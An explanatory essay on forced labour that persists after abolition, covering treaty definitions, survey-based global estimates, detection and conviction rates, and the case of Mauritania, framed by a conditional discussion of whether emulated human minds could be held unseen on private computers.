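# Hidden forced labour after abolition, and whether emulated minds could be held unseen on private computers

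## What a ban on slavery does, and what an emulated mind would be

Every country has outlawed slavery, yet an estimated 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, most of them out of sight of inspectors and courts. Some researchers hope to one day reproduce a particular person's brain as a computer program, which they call whole brain emulation. If forced labour continues out of sight, what would happen to minds that run as programs on someone's computer?

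No one has emulated a human brain, so the claims below about emulated minds are conditional. The legal terms come from the documented history of human servitude.

### Slavery and forced labour in law

The Slavery Convention of 1926, whose text appears in the US State Department's *Treaty Series No. 778*, defines slavery as the "status or condition of a person" over whom somebody exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership", such as the power to sell, lend or bequeath them. The supplementary convention of 1956 and the 1998 Statute of the International Criminal Court both repeat this definition in substance, according to the United Nations' note on the treaty, *Slavery Convention*. A government can cancel slavery as a legal status, but the definition also covers a person's actual condition. A woman whom one family hands to another as a wedding gift is therefore a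 slave under the treaty even where the law has no such category.

Forced labour does not require that anyone own the worker. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines it as work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person has not volunteered. The treaty makes exceptions, including for emergencies that endanger the population and for minor communal services on which the community has been consulted. It also let governments keep using forced labour for public purposes during a transitional period, but a 2014 Protocol deleted those provisions.

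The two definitions only partly overlap. A deckhand whose captain has locked up his passport may be in forced labour even though nobody claims to own him, and a slave whose master has no use for her this year is still a slave. (The global estimates count forced labour and forced marriage together as "modern slavery", an umbrella term that does not mean legal ownership.) This difference matters more for programs than for people. The owner of an emulation that sits switched off on a disk exacts no forced labour from it, but he can sell, lend or destroy it whenever he likes.

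"Abolition" can mean that a state ends slavery as a legal status, makes slaveholding a crime, or punishes slaveholders. These acts may happen decades apart.

When a state abolishes the legal status of slavery, a master can no longer sue for the return of a runaway or enforce a contract for the sale of a person. But a master who keeps people through fear, or because they have nowhere else to go, may still be committing no offence. Making slaveholding a crime gives the police a reason to enter and prosecutors a charge to bring. Even then, offenders are punished only if they are arrested, convicted and made to serve a sentence. Mauritania ended the legal status in 1981, made slaveholding a crime only in 2007 and has rarely punished it. Article 25 of the 1930 Forced Labour Convention obliges states both to make the exaction of forced labour a criminal offence and to ensure that the penalties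 are adequate and strictly enforced.

### The enforcement chain

A ban on slavery frees a person through several steps, which make up the enforcement chain. Somebody outside has to learn that a person is in forced labour. The victim, or someone acting for her, has to complain to an authority that can act. The police or a labour inspector has to investigate, and a court has to convict. Finally, the offender has to serve the sentence, and the victim has to be free in practice, with papers, a place to live and no need to go back.

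An invented example shows how quickly cases disappear along the way. Take a country with 1,000 people in forced labour, where each step succeeds half the time. Outsiders learn of 500 of them. Complaints follow for 250, investigations for 125 and convictions for about 62. Some 31 people end up free with their exploiters punished, or roughly 3%. In symbols,

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031,

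where each p is the share of cases that pass a step out of those that reached it. No single figure in the example looks scandalous. An official in charge of any one step could fairly report that half of his cases went through.

Because P is a product of its factors, it can never be larger than the smallest of them. If the authorities detect only 1% of cases, then even perfect police, courts and shelters will together free at most 1% of the victims. The detection rate, which is the share of cases that the authorities identify in a given period, therefore limits what the later stages can achieve, and a government that spends money on judges while detection stays at 1% will gain very little. The later stages still matter, since P is zero in a country that finds every victim but convicts nobody.

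Offenders can make the same calculation. With a P of 3%, a ten-year sentence amounts to an expected punishment of less than four months. Doubling the sentence to twenty years raises that to less than eight months, which is still a light punishment if the labour is profitable.

Real cases don't always follow the model. Some people escape without a court's help, and some offenders pay a fine while the victim goes back to work for them. The chain is most useful for asking at which step a country's cases dropped out.

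### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) defines brain emulations as programs that "digitally replicate brains in physical detail", including the wiring, the activity and the way connections change over time. The longer work it summarises, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation must do so by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write just as she did, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. By this definition, a chatbot that imitates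 someone's dead aunt is not an emulation of her, so a law that freed emulations would not cover it.

Making one would take three stages: scan, model, run.

The scan has two parts. While the brain is alive, researchers record its activity, because a wiring map alone does not show how strongly one cell drives another. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The scan destroys the brain, so with present methods the person being emulated would be dead before the program first ran.

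To build the model, researchers give each neuron in the map an equation. In the simplest common version, a neuron adds up the current arriving from its neighbours and leaks a little of it away. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, passes a signal on and returns to its starting value. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments, track its separate ion channels, or let connections strengthen and weaken with use. A program presumably needs some such change in its connections to learn and remember. Nobody yet knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as a question for experiment.

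To run the model, a computer works through all the equations in small steps of time. It also has to send the model signals that stand in for sight, sound and touch, and use the model's outgoing signals to move a robotic or virtual body. Whoever owns the computer controls the signals in both directions, so an emulation could speak only to those its owner connected it to. It could not shout from a window, as a domestic servant behind a locked door can.

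At any instant, a running emulation is a very large set of numbers in memory, so its owner could copy, move or delete it like an ordinary file.

The owner of an emulated mind could copy it. Each copy would start with the same memories but then live separately, so a court that freed one would not free the others. He could pause it, perhaps during an inspection, and if he also kept clocks and news from it, it could not tell afterwards that time had passed. He could reset it to an earlier saved state, which would erase whatever it had learned since, including any complaint it had tried to make. It is hard to say what consent would mean under those conditions. If the emulation refused a day's work, the owner could reset it and ask again in a friendlier tone, and he might eventually get a sincere yes. He could also delete it, which would remove both the victim and the main witness. If the copy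 had been secret from the start, no family would miss it and no official record would show that it was gone.

These are inferences from the fact that an emulation would be software, and nobody has observed them in an emulated mind. They could also make captivity easier to expose in at least one way. A sympathetic technician could smuggle a copy out of the building, giving investigators a witness who remembered everything up to the moment of copying, though this would not help the original.

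Where the program ran would matter as much as what it was. Private compute is hardware whose owner controls who may see what runs on it, such as a rack of machines in a cellar or a company's own data centre. It could hide an emulation roughly as a private house can hide a domestic servant. Outsiders may notice the building and the electricity bill, but they do not see who is inside unless the owner lets them in or a court orders him to.

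### How far the science has got

Nothing close to a human emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no group has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling single cells apart. The closest attempts have covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a millimetre-long worm. Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals. The largest so far, according to the MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, came out in 2026 and covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many. The largest piece of one mapped down to its synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People have fully checked 104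 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Teams have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but they filled in the wiring from statistics and coarse scans, so these networks don't reproduce any particular person's brain.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published code rested on a brain model from 2024 and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. In *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explained which parts of the 2024 model were measured and which were assumed. Only the layout of the wiring and the number of contacts come from the map of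 the fly's brain connections. Another program predicted whether each connection excites or inhibits, and the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure them cell by cell. The model predicted which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis towards sugar, and tests on living flies confirmed some of its predictions but not others.

That is real science, but it is a long way short of an upload. In September, the male fly's map set off a wave of home-made demonstrations, with virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had in effect learned a single track.

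The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away", and Maximilian Schons, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see one. He once found the idea absurd. A 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain was up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing $7–21 billion, but he now believes newer methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. The two forecasts are hardly independent, since Schons is an author of the 2025 report, an Allen Institute scientist took part in it, and both forecasts come from people who want the work to go ahead.

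### The assumption of a freedom law

Suppose that the technique does one day work, and that a law already recognises emulations as persons who may not be owned, covers every copy, and makes holding one a crime. Whether a legislature would pass such a law would depend partly on whether emulations have experiences, which Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave aside, but the problem of enforcement arises either way. An emulation would have the same protection that a Mauritanian slave has had on paper since 2007. It would have no legal owner, and a prosecutor could charge the person holding it, but someone would still have to find out that it was running.

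## Counting forced labour that no register shows

To calculate a detection rate, one has to know how many people are in forced labour, including those no authority has found. The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), the human rights group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) estimated this number in *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022). The report estimates that 49.6 million people, or nearly one in every 150, were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages.

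The forced-labour estimate is based mainly on household surveys that identified 2,990 adults, not on a count of every person in forced labour. The statisticians derived most of the other numbers from those surveys. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (ILO, Walk Free and IOM, 2025) set out the full methodology three years after the figures came out.

| Component | People on any day in 2021 | Basis of the estimate |
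|---|---|---|
| Labour exploitation by private employers | 17.4 million | Household surveys in 68 countries; for children, case records scaled to the surveys |
| Forced commercial sexual exploitation | 6.3 million | Case records of trafficking victims, scaled to the surveys |
| Forced labour imposed by states | 3.9 million | Comments by ILO supervisors, then UN, NGO, academic and press reports |
| Forced marriage | 22 million | Household surveys in 75 countries |

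Private employers and traffickers account for 86% of forced labour, and states for 14%. More than half of state-imposed forced labour is abuse of compulsory prison labour, and most of the rest is abuse of conscription or forced work for economic development.

These still seem to be the latest figures. Walk Free's *Global findings* gives the 2021 total, and so does The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery* (2026), a report from an anti-slavery forum in Nairobi that October.

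### Whom the surveys ask

The ILO's first two estimates, in 2005 and 2012, used reported cases and a method called capture-recapture, which biologists also use to count fish. Suppose two independent searches each find 100 victims, and ten people appear on both lists. Each search has found a tenth of the other's victims, and presumably about a tenth of all victims, so there are around 1,000. The general formula is N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m, where N is the total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of victims on each list, and m is the number on both. Some victims may have no chance of appearing on any list, and the formula leaves them out.

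Since the 2017 edition, the estimates have been based on household surveys instead. Gallup, the polling company, added questions about forced labour to its annual World Poll in 68 countries between 2017 and 2020. It interviewed 77,914 people aged 15 or over, typically 1,000 to 1,200 in each country, at home until the pandemic and by telephone in 2020. Interviewers chose households by following a random route through sampled districts, then used a table of random numbers to choose one person in each. Gallup left out people in institutions, places where its staff might be in danger, and some remote areas reachable only on foot, by animal or in a small boat.

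A sample of a thousand may contain only a few people who have been in forced labour. To find more cases, the interviewers also asked about each respondent's spouse or partner, parents, children and siblings, wherever they lived. This extended the surveys to 628,598 people, about eight per interview. A person with many relatives is more likely to be mentioned, so the statisticians divided each respondent's weight by the size of the family.

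Asking relatives also lets a survey count people whom no interviewer could have met, such as a brother on a building site abroad, but it misses anyone who has no family or whose family has lost touch with them.

### The two tests

An adult was counted only if the work was involuntary and someone was enforcing it with a penalty. These are the two elements of the 1930 definition.

Interviewers used twelve questions to test for involuntary work, such as whether anyone in the family had been made to work against their will for very low or no wages, to repay a debt, or "for a master or as a slave". If someone said yes, the interviewer asked how the employer kept the person from quitting and wrote down the answer word for word. Coders later checked whether the answer described a penalty. To enter the main estimate, the case also had to fall within the past five years and involve work other than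 commercial sex, which the organisations estimated separately.

The count depended heavily on how coders classified people's answers. Unwanted overtime did not count unless the respondent mentioned a threat, and neither did late wages or the need to eat. But if a worker said he would have been fired, the coders recorded a threat of dismissal, which did count. One in five people in forced labour had experienced abuse of their vulnerability through such threats, and 36% had employers who deliberately withheld their wages, the most common form of coercion. Confinement and physical violence were less common. The definition behind the figure of 27.6 million is broader than the physical confinement many people probably imagine.

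The organisations also had to decide how to count people who gave no clear answer about the penalty. About 6% of those asked refused to answer. The organisations counted them as victims, reasoning that they might fear reprisals, and this choice raises the total. They left out the nearly 19% who said they did not know, which lowers it.

### What people say about their relatives

The surveys identified 2,990 adults who had been in forced labour during the previous five years, or 4.8 per thousand. But the rate depended heavily on whom respondents were talking about. It was 15.6 per thousand for respondents themselves, 8.0 for their spouses and partners, 3.1 for their brothers and sisters, and 1.6 for their children.

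The gap between respondents and siblings is hard to explain by real differences in risk. Most siblings grew up in the same family, and Gallup could as easily have chosen them, so the rates should be similar. Either respondents exaggerate what happened to them or they don't know what happened to their brothers and sisters. The ILO, Walk Free and IOM mention both possibilities but cannot say which is right.

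They settled on a compromise. Roughly speaking,

estimate = α × (rate from people's own accounts) + (1 − α) × (rate from accounts of relatives).

If people's own accounts are accurate, α should be 1. If people exaggerate about themselves by as much as they understate about relatives, α should be 0.5. The organisations chose 0.75 because it is halfway between the two.

The choice of α makes a large difference. The raw rate for all relatives together is about 3.2 per thousand, which becomes 12.5 per thousand over five years with an α of 0.75, 9.4 with 0.5 and 15.6 with 1. These rates are unweighted and the published estimate involves further steps, but changing α within this range moves the result by about 25% in either direction. Applied to the 23.7 million people in forced labour outside state schemes, that would be some six million people more or fewer.

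Faulty memory also makes forced labour hard to count. 2,276 adults had last been in forced labour within the past year, but only 714 had last been in it one to five years before. ILO, Walk Free and IOM take this drop as a sign of substantial memory failures. It must also have another cause, because the question was about the most recent episode, so anyone still in forced labour was counted in the past year. The three organisations considered multiplying the past year's cases by five, which would have given 11,380 cases instead of 2,990, but rejected this because people also tend to remember old events as more recent than they were.

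### From 2,990 adults to a world total

The surveys recorded everyone who had been in forced labour at any time in five years, which is called a flow. The headline is a stock, the number on a given day. The two are linked by

stock = flow × average share of the period spent in forced labour.

The methodology illustrates this with twelve people observed at five points in time. Five of them are in forced labour at some point, for an average of three of the five observations, so the stock is 5 × 3/5 = 3. The conversion depends on how long each person's forced labour lasted, which respondents may know only vaguely when the person is a relative.

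The estimates cover 189 countries and territories, so 121 of them had no survey. For these the statisticians used a regression, fitted to the surveyed countries:

yⱼ = xⱼb + eⱼ,

where yⱼ is the rate of forced labour in country j, xⱼ contains the country's characteristics, b measures how strongly each one goes together with forced labour, and eⱼ is the error. They tried 22 models and kept one with two kinds of information, the country's region and its international migrant workers. National income did not reliably improve the prediction. They then multiplied each predicted rate by the country's adult population and added the results to those from the surveys.

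No country in Northern America had a survey, so the statisticians treated the region as part of Northern, Southern and Western Europe. The figure for the United States therefore comes from a pattern observed elsewhere.

The last adjustment counted people in the region where they had been exploited. If a man whom Gallup interviewed at home in South Asia had been in forced labour in the Gulf, he belongs in the Arab States' total. This changes the regional figures but not the world figure. The adjusted rate is highest in the Arab States, at 5.3 per thousand people, and lowest in Africa, at 2.9.

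Few people tell a pollster about forced prostitution, so the surveys found too few cases of sexual exploitation to use. The organisations instead used the Counter-Trafficking Data Collaborative, a pool of anonymised records from groups that help trafficking victims. From 42,613 usable records, they estimated the odds that a victim was in sexual rather than labour exploitation, and applied those odds to the survey results. They estimated forced labour among children in a similar way.

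This assumes that the records, after modelling, reflect the true mix of victims. If charities find women in brothels more easily than men on farms, the records overrepresent the women, and 6.3 million is too high. An error in the survey estimate would also carry over to the sexual-exploitation figure, which is scaled from it.

### Has forced labour grown since 2016?

An estimated 27.6 million people are in forced labour, up 2.7 million from 24.9 million in the 2016 estimates. ILO, Walk Free and IOM call this "a simple comparison". The rate rose from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people.

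Population growth accounts for more than half of the increase. At the 2016 rate, between 26 and 27 million people would have been in forced labour in 2021, which leaves roughly a million of the increase unexplained.

Changes in method could account for all of that million. Between the two editions the organisations adopted new international guidelines on what counts as forced labour, conducted some surveys by telephone, and changed how they estimated figures for countries without surveys, having treated the surveyed countries as a random sample in 2016. The share of respondents who reported their own forced labour rose by half, from 10.4 to 15.6 per thousand, while the published rate rose by only about 3%. The raw figures are no more reliable as a trend, because the two rounds of surveys covered different sets of countries. The estimates give an idea of the scale of forced labour, but they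 cannot show whether it became more common.

### The critics

Much of the published criticism of such figures targeted the Global Slavery Index, Walk Free's ranking of countries. Its global estimate rose from 29.8 million people in 2013 to 35.8 million in 2014 and 45.8 million in 2016. In *Proper Methodology and Methods of Collecting and Analyzing Slavery Data* (2014), Andrew Guth and colleagues argued that the Index had serious methodological weaknesses and questioned whether anyone could replicate it. They also thought that poor numbers did harm because governments and charities would base policy on them. In *What's Wrong with the Global Slavery Index?* (2017), the lawyer Anne Gallagher criticised its unverified assumptions and its use of "modern slavery", a term that international law does not define.

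Walk Free attributed the 2014 increase mainly to better measurement. This is a fair defence of the newer figure, but also an admission that the increase did not show that slavery had grown.

The joint estimates answer some of these objections. Forced labour at least has a treaty definition, and an international conference of labour statisticians agreed in 2018 on how to measure it. Walk Free commissioned an independent review of the 2017 method, and the three organisations drew on it and on two meetings of experts for the new edition. Outsiders have been able to read the questions, the coding rules and the reasons for setting α at 0.75 only since 2025, three years after the headline figure came out.

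The objection to applying some countries' results to others still holds, because most countries in the estimate have no survey. Errors for individual countries can cancel out in a world total, but they remain in each country's own figure. A ranking of countries by predicted rates mostly reflects the variables used to make the predictions.

Bukeni Waruzi of the charity Free the Slaves told the Nairobi forum that the total is probably too low because many victims never appear in statistics. This objection applies less to household surveys than to police figures, since surveys do not depend on anyone having reported a crime. But the surveys miss people in closed institutions and conflict zones, and the ILO, Walk Free and IOM warn that their figure for children may be "just the tip of the iceberg".

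### How many victims the authorities find

Governments count trafficking victims more regularly than they count people in forced labour, so any worldwide detection rate has to draw on trafficking statistics. The two categories overlap, but ILO, Walk Free and IOM say that the extent is unknown. Under the UN's Palermo Protocol of 2000, trafficking an adult involves an act such as recruiting or harbouring, a means such as force or fraud, and the purpose of exploitation. A recruiter can therefore be guilty of trafficking before the victim has done any work. Trafficking also covers organ removal, which need not involve forced labour. Conversely, a woman whose employer starts to threaten her may be in forced labour although nobody trafficked her.

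Reports often don't make this distinction. The U.S. State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* opens with an estimate that 27 million people are exploited for "labor, services, and commercial sex", which appears to be the forced-labour estimate under another name.

For the world as a whole, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects national figures. Authorities identified 202,478 trafficking victims between 2020 and 2023, according to Baykan Atalay and Çanakcı (2026), in *Women, girls remain most vulnerable to human trafficking worldwide*, or about 50,600 a year. Dividing by the 27.6 million people in forced labour gives

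50,600 / 27,600,000 ≈ 0.18%,

or about one victim found each year for every 545 people in forced labour. If one takes only victims of trafficking for forced labour, 42% of the total, and compares them with the 17.4 million people in private labour exploitation, the rate falls to 0.12%.

These are yearly rates, and forced labour can last for years. At a constant rate of 0.18% a year, even someone held for five years would have less than a 1% chance of being found.

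The U.S. State Department published its 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report on 8 October (*Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report*, 2026). *الخارجية الآمريكية*, by the Mauritanian news site Sahara Medias (2026), gives the report's totals for Africa in 2025: 19,289 victims identified, 3,181 prosecutions and 872 convictions. There were 292 convictions specifically for forced labour. An estimated 3.8 million Africans are in forced labour, so a similar calculation gives a detection rate of 0.5% and one conviction for about every 4,400 people.

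A larger share of victims thus appears to be identified in Africa than worldwide. This difference may be an artefact. The State Department usually groups North Africa with the Middle East, so the two sources may cover different countries, and the survey-based estimate for Africa may be too low.

The uncertainty about the estimates matters much less here than it did for the trend. If the world had only a tenth as many people in forced labour as the organisations estimate, authorities would still find fewer than 2% of them a year. For authorities to find half of them a year, the true number would have to be about 100,000. At any plausible number, most cases drop out of the enforcement chain at detection.

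Missing data could distort the rate in either direction. China has given the State Department incomplete trafficking data for nine years in a row and reported no identified victims in the latest period, according to ANI's *US State Department report keeps China in Tier 3 over forced labour* (2026). Officials there often handle cases with signs of forced labour as administrative matters, which keeps them out of trafficking statistics. The American count also depends on an office that lost 71% of its staff in 2025, according to Lewis and Brunnstrom's Reuters report, *U.S. puts Brazil, South Africa on human trafficking watch list*.

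More screening does not always reveal how much forced labour there is. Hong Kong carried out about 12,100 initial screenings in 2025 and identified 15 victims, all residents who had been forced to work in scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia. It found nobody exploited in Hong Kong itself, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rejects US downgrade to lowest tier in human trafficking report* (2026). The city's government says that trafficking has never been prevalent there, while the US State Department faults its efforts to identify victims. The screening figures fit both views, because finding no cases within Hong Kong may mean either that there are none or that the screening misses them.

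### Who gets found

Of the victims that authorities detected in 2024, 40% had been trafficked for sexual exploitation and 38% for forced labour, according to the UNODC press release in Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026). But in the global estimates, people in private labour exploitation outnumber those in commercial sexual exploitation by nearly three to one. Together, these figures suggest that authorities are about three times as likely to detect a victim of sexual exploitation as a victim of forced labour. If the case records have inflated the estimate of sexual exploitation, the difference is even larger.

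Police may also find victims without recognising them as such. Infobae's *La detección mundial de niñas explotadas sexualmente aumentó un 78% desde 2019* (2026) reported that people forced to commit crimes made up 8% of detected trafficking victims in 2024, up from about 1% a decade earlier. Many work in the scam centres of mainland South-East Asia, which have an estimated 300,000 workers. The recruits arrive on false job offers and then face confinement, invented debts and working days of 12 to 16 hours. UNODC warns that police may treat them as fraudsters, in which case the state may punish them. The surveys behind the 2021 estimates ended in 2020 and probably captured little of this.

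Few trafficking cases in Kenya end in conviction. The Global Slavery Index puts 269,000 people there in modern slavery, a figure that includes forced marriage. In 2025 the authorities investigated 43 trafficking cases, prosecuted 14 and convicted six people, down from 21 in 2024, according to Capital FM's *Kenya identifies more trafficking victims but convictions plunge, US report finds* (2026). Five of the six were sex traffickers, and the sixth, convicted of labour trafficking, received ten years. Kenya identified more victims than in 2024, but this did not lead to more convictions within the year. Another 103 prosecutions were still under way, and the authorities often charged recruiters with lesser offences such as failing to register their companies.

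Governments worldwide brought 18,774 trafficking prosecutions in 2023, double the number ten years earlier, according to a fact sheet by USGLC, an American coalition that campaigns for foreign aid. That is still only about one prosecution for every 1,500 people in forced labour. AIM's *The 2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025) describes convictions for labour trafficking as the highest yet. Trafficking convictions overall rose by 24% between 2022 and 2024, according to UNODC figures cited in 24.kg's *Number of human trafficking victims rises in Central Asia*. The total number of victims detected hardly changed over the same period.

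### What forced labour earns

John Richmond, a former American anti-trafficking ambassador, told the Nairobi forum that trafficking earns about $236 billion a year and carries little risk of punishment. The figure matches the ILO's 2024 estimate of the illegal profits from forced labour in the private economy.

The ILO did not have the exploiters' accounts, so it estimated their profits. It multiplied the number of people in forced labour, taken from the 2021 global estimates, by the average yearly profit per victim, which it worked out separately for different regions and kinds of work. The total of $236 billion a year averages about $10,000 for each of the 23.7 million people in privately imposed forced labour, but commercial sexual exploitation produces nearly three-quarters of the profits from about a quarter of the victims.

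Any error in the estimated number of victims carries over into the profit estimate. The profit estimate is especially sensitive to the number of people in sexual exploitation, because profits per victim are highest there, and that number is based on case records rather than surveys. The total could easily be wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

Even so, the low expected punishment leaves a clear incentive to use forced labour. If each of the 872 people convicted in Africa in 2025 had received ten years, as the labour trafficker in Kenya did, the sentences spread over 3.8 million people in forced labour would average about 20 hours in prison for each worker held for a year.

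## Mauritania, where slavery was outlawed in 1981 and is rarely punished

Mauritania, a largely desert country of just under five million people in north-west Africa, abolished slavery later than any other state, and some Mauritanians are still born into it. In descent-based slavery a child takes her mother's status, so a family that claims to own the mother also claims the child, and the master's children later inherit both. The practice can therefore continue for generations without a slave market.

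Most of what outsiders know comes from people who escaped and from the groups that helped them. Shahinian, then the UN's special rapporteur on slavery, relied on such interviews in *Mission to Mauritania* (2010). The people she met had left relatives behind with their masters. The masters had controlled where they went, worked them long hours for little or no pay, and given girls away as wedding presents. She judged this to be slavery under the 1926 treaty. People who escape may have had harsher masters than those who stay, or lived nearer a town, so their accounts are better evidence that slavery exists than of what it is usually like.

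### Masters and slaves

The Beydane, or White Moors, are of Arab and Berber descent and dominate the government, the army and the courts. Their ancestors raided Black African communities for slaves. The descendants of those captives, the Haratine or Black Moors, speak the same Arabic as the Beydane, and most documented slavery is among them. *A Roadmap To Where?* (Baxter, Garcia and colleagues, 2014), a study by American law students, puts the Haratine at about 40% of the population and the Beydane at 30%. Most Haratine now live apart from their traditional masters, according to the *Joint submission for the Universal Periodic Review of Mauritania* (2015) by Anti-Slavery International, Minority Rights Group International and the Mauritanian organisation SOS-Esclaves.

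The other 30% belong to Black communities such as the Soninke, Wolof and Fulani, which have slave castes of their own. Among the Soninke, people of slave descent are not allowed to pray in the front row of the mosque or be buried in the same cemetery as their masters.

An enslaved woman in a master's household usually works from before sunrise until after sunset. She looks after his children, fetches water and firewood, pounds millet and moves tents made of heavy animal skins. Shahinian reports that masters frequently beat these women and sometimes rape them. Enslaved children in the countryside herd livestock and grow food, while those in towns more often do housework. The US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* describes children working from the age of five.

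Masters rarely consent to a slave's marriage. A master who does may gain the labour of the husband as well as the children. He can break up the couple later, usually by driving the man away, because a husband might persuade his wife to leave him. Many slaves do not know who their father was, which causes trouble when they apply for papers.

### Why people stay

Some masters confine people to a house or camp, but most of what keeps slaves in place works without a lock.

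A slave depends on her master for food, clothes and shelter, and often for land. A 1983 law gave all land to the state and ended tribal ownership. But Obokata, who held the same UN post as Shahinian, visited in 2022 and heard that Haratine still farm only as long as their masters allow it and lose their fields when they become free (*Visit to Mauritania*, 2023). Those who leave mostly end up in shanty towns and work as porters, night watchmen or domestic servants, sometimes for their former master's relatives. Some go back to their masters because they cannot support themselves.

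A master can also use a woman's children to hold her. He lends or gives a child to another household and does not tell the mother where the child is. She is then unlikely to run away, since only he knows how to find the child.

Religious teaching makes escape seem sinful as well as risky. Many Haratine quoted a saying to Obokata: "Paradise is under your master's foot". Shahinian met a former slave who had gone back for her elderly mother, who was blind. The mother refused to leave because she could not imagine another life and feared God would punish her. The mother left on the second attempt, and a charity helped her recover her sight. The country's most authoritative council of religious scholars has declared slavery incompatible with Islam, but its fatwas only help people who hear of them.

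Former slaves often have no identity papers. Mauritanians must be in the civil register to attend school beyond the primary level, take a formal job, use a bank or vote. Registration requires documents such as birth and marriage certificates, which masters seldom obtained for their slaves. The children of former slaves have the same difficulty because they cannot prove who their parents were. Single mothers can now register children in their own names, and courts can issue affidavits in place of missing records, but some local officials refuse to apply these rules to people of slave descent.

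Someone who runs away may also have to cross hundreds of kilometres of desert, and nomadic masters can take their slaves over the border into Mali or Algeria. Many slaves in remote areas have never heard that slavery is illegal. Some former slaves told Obokata that they found out only when their masters sent them away to hide from investigating officials, who failed to find them.

### Four laws in a century

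In 1905, French colonial officials extended France's 1848 abolition of slavery to Mauritania by decree. But Baxter and colleagues recount that officials largely tolerated slavery, because they thought it was so embedded in local custom, property and religion that society would collapse without it. Masters especially resisted freeing women, whose children replenished the workforce. Mauritania's 1961 constitution adopted the principles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which rule out slavery, but again little changed.

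In 1980 the sale of a woman called M'Barka in the town of Atar caused a public outcry. President Haidalla announced the abolition of slavery that year, and his announcement became an order with the force of law on 9 November 1981, which is why Shahinian's report dates abolition to 1980 and most other accounts to 1981. The order contained no penalty, and the compensation it promised was for the slaveholders. A national commission was to work out the details, but Shahinian found no evidence that it was ever set up.

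Parliament made slaveholding a crime in September 2007, with a penalty of five to ten years in prison and a fine of roughly $2,000 to $4,000. Lesser offences, such as taking a slave's earnings or keeping a slave's child out of school, carried six months to two years. Officials and police officers who ignored a report of slavery could also go to prison. But their own colleagues were responsible for prosecuting them, and nobody had done so by March 2015, according to Anti-Slavery International.

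Accounts differ on who could start a case under the 2007 law. Shahinian cites a section that let human rights associations denounce violations and assist victims. Anti-Slavery International and its partners wrote that the authorities could investigate only if the victim herself complained, and that no organisation could complain for her. Obokata adds that victims could not sue for damages and had to wait for the state to bring charges. Perhaps an association could report what it knew but had no standing to pursue a case. In practice, cases depended largely on the victim, who might rely on the accused for food.

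A new law in August 2015 raised the penalty for slavery to between 10 and 20 years in prison and declared it a crime against humanity, as the constitution had done since 2012. It gave victims free legal aid and the right to sue. It also let human rights organisations bring cases on a victim's behalf, which Anti-Slavery International (2015) considered the most useful change. A decree in January 2016 set up three special courts, in the capital Nouakchott, the port of Nouadhibou, and Nema in the far east.

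But only organisations that have been on the official register for at least five years have this right. They pay their own costs and cannot act until a victim comes to them. In 2015 the leaders of the Initiative for the Resurgence of the Abolitionist Movement (IRA), a prominent anti-slavery group, were in prison for belonging to an illegal organisation. IRA had repeatedly applied for registration and received no answer. Because the five years start only at registration, officials can keep a group out of court for years by ignoring its application. A 2021 law lets associations register without prior permission, though a newly registered group would still have to wait five years.

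The 2015 law also gave former slaves no secure right to the land they farmed, although the government's 2014 plan had made land reform a central aim.

### Complaints that never reached a judge

In September 2011, a 20-year-old woman called Mbarka L. in the case files escaped from her masters and, with help from the anti-slavery group IRA, complained to the police in the town of Kaedi. The police and the prosecutor told her that the place she had escaped from was in another region. The deputy governor of that region said he had no jurisdiction either and sent her supporters to a prefect, who told a district chief to send the police. The police visited the masters but did not investigate.

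Meanwhile the masters had sent Mbarka's relatives, whom they still held as slaves, to talk her out of the complaint. When she refused, she was assaulted and then accused of fornication and filial disobedience. The authorities who had found no jurisdiction over her slavery complaint arrested her. They released her under pressure from campaigners, but the charges were still open in 2015.

The same month, a 50-year-old man told the police in Boutilimit that his master had beaten him for refusing to drive some cattle to work. The prosecutor charged the master with battery but not with slavery. Members of the master's tribe pressured the man, he received an envelope with about €150, and he withdrew his complaint.

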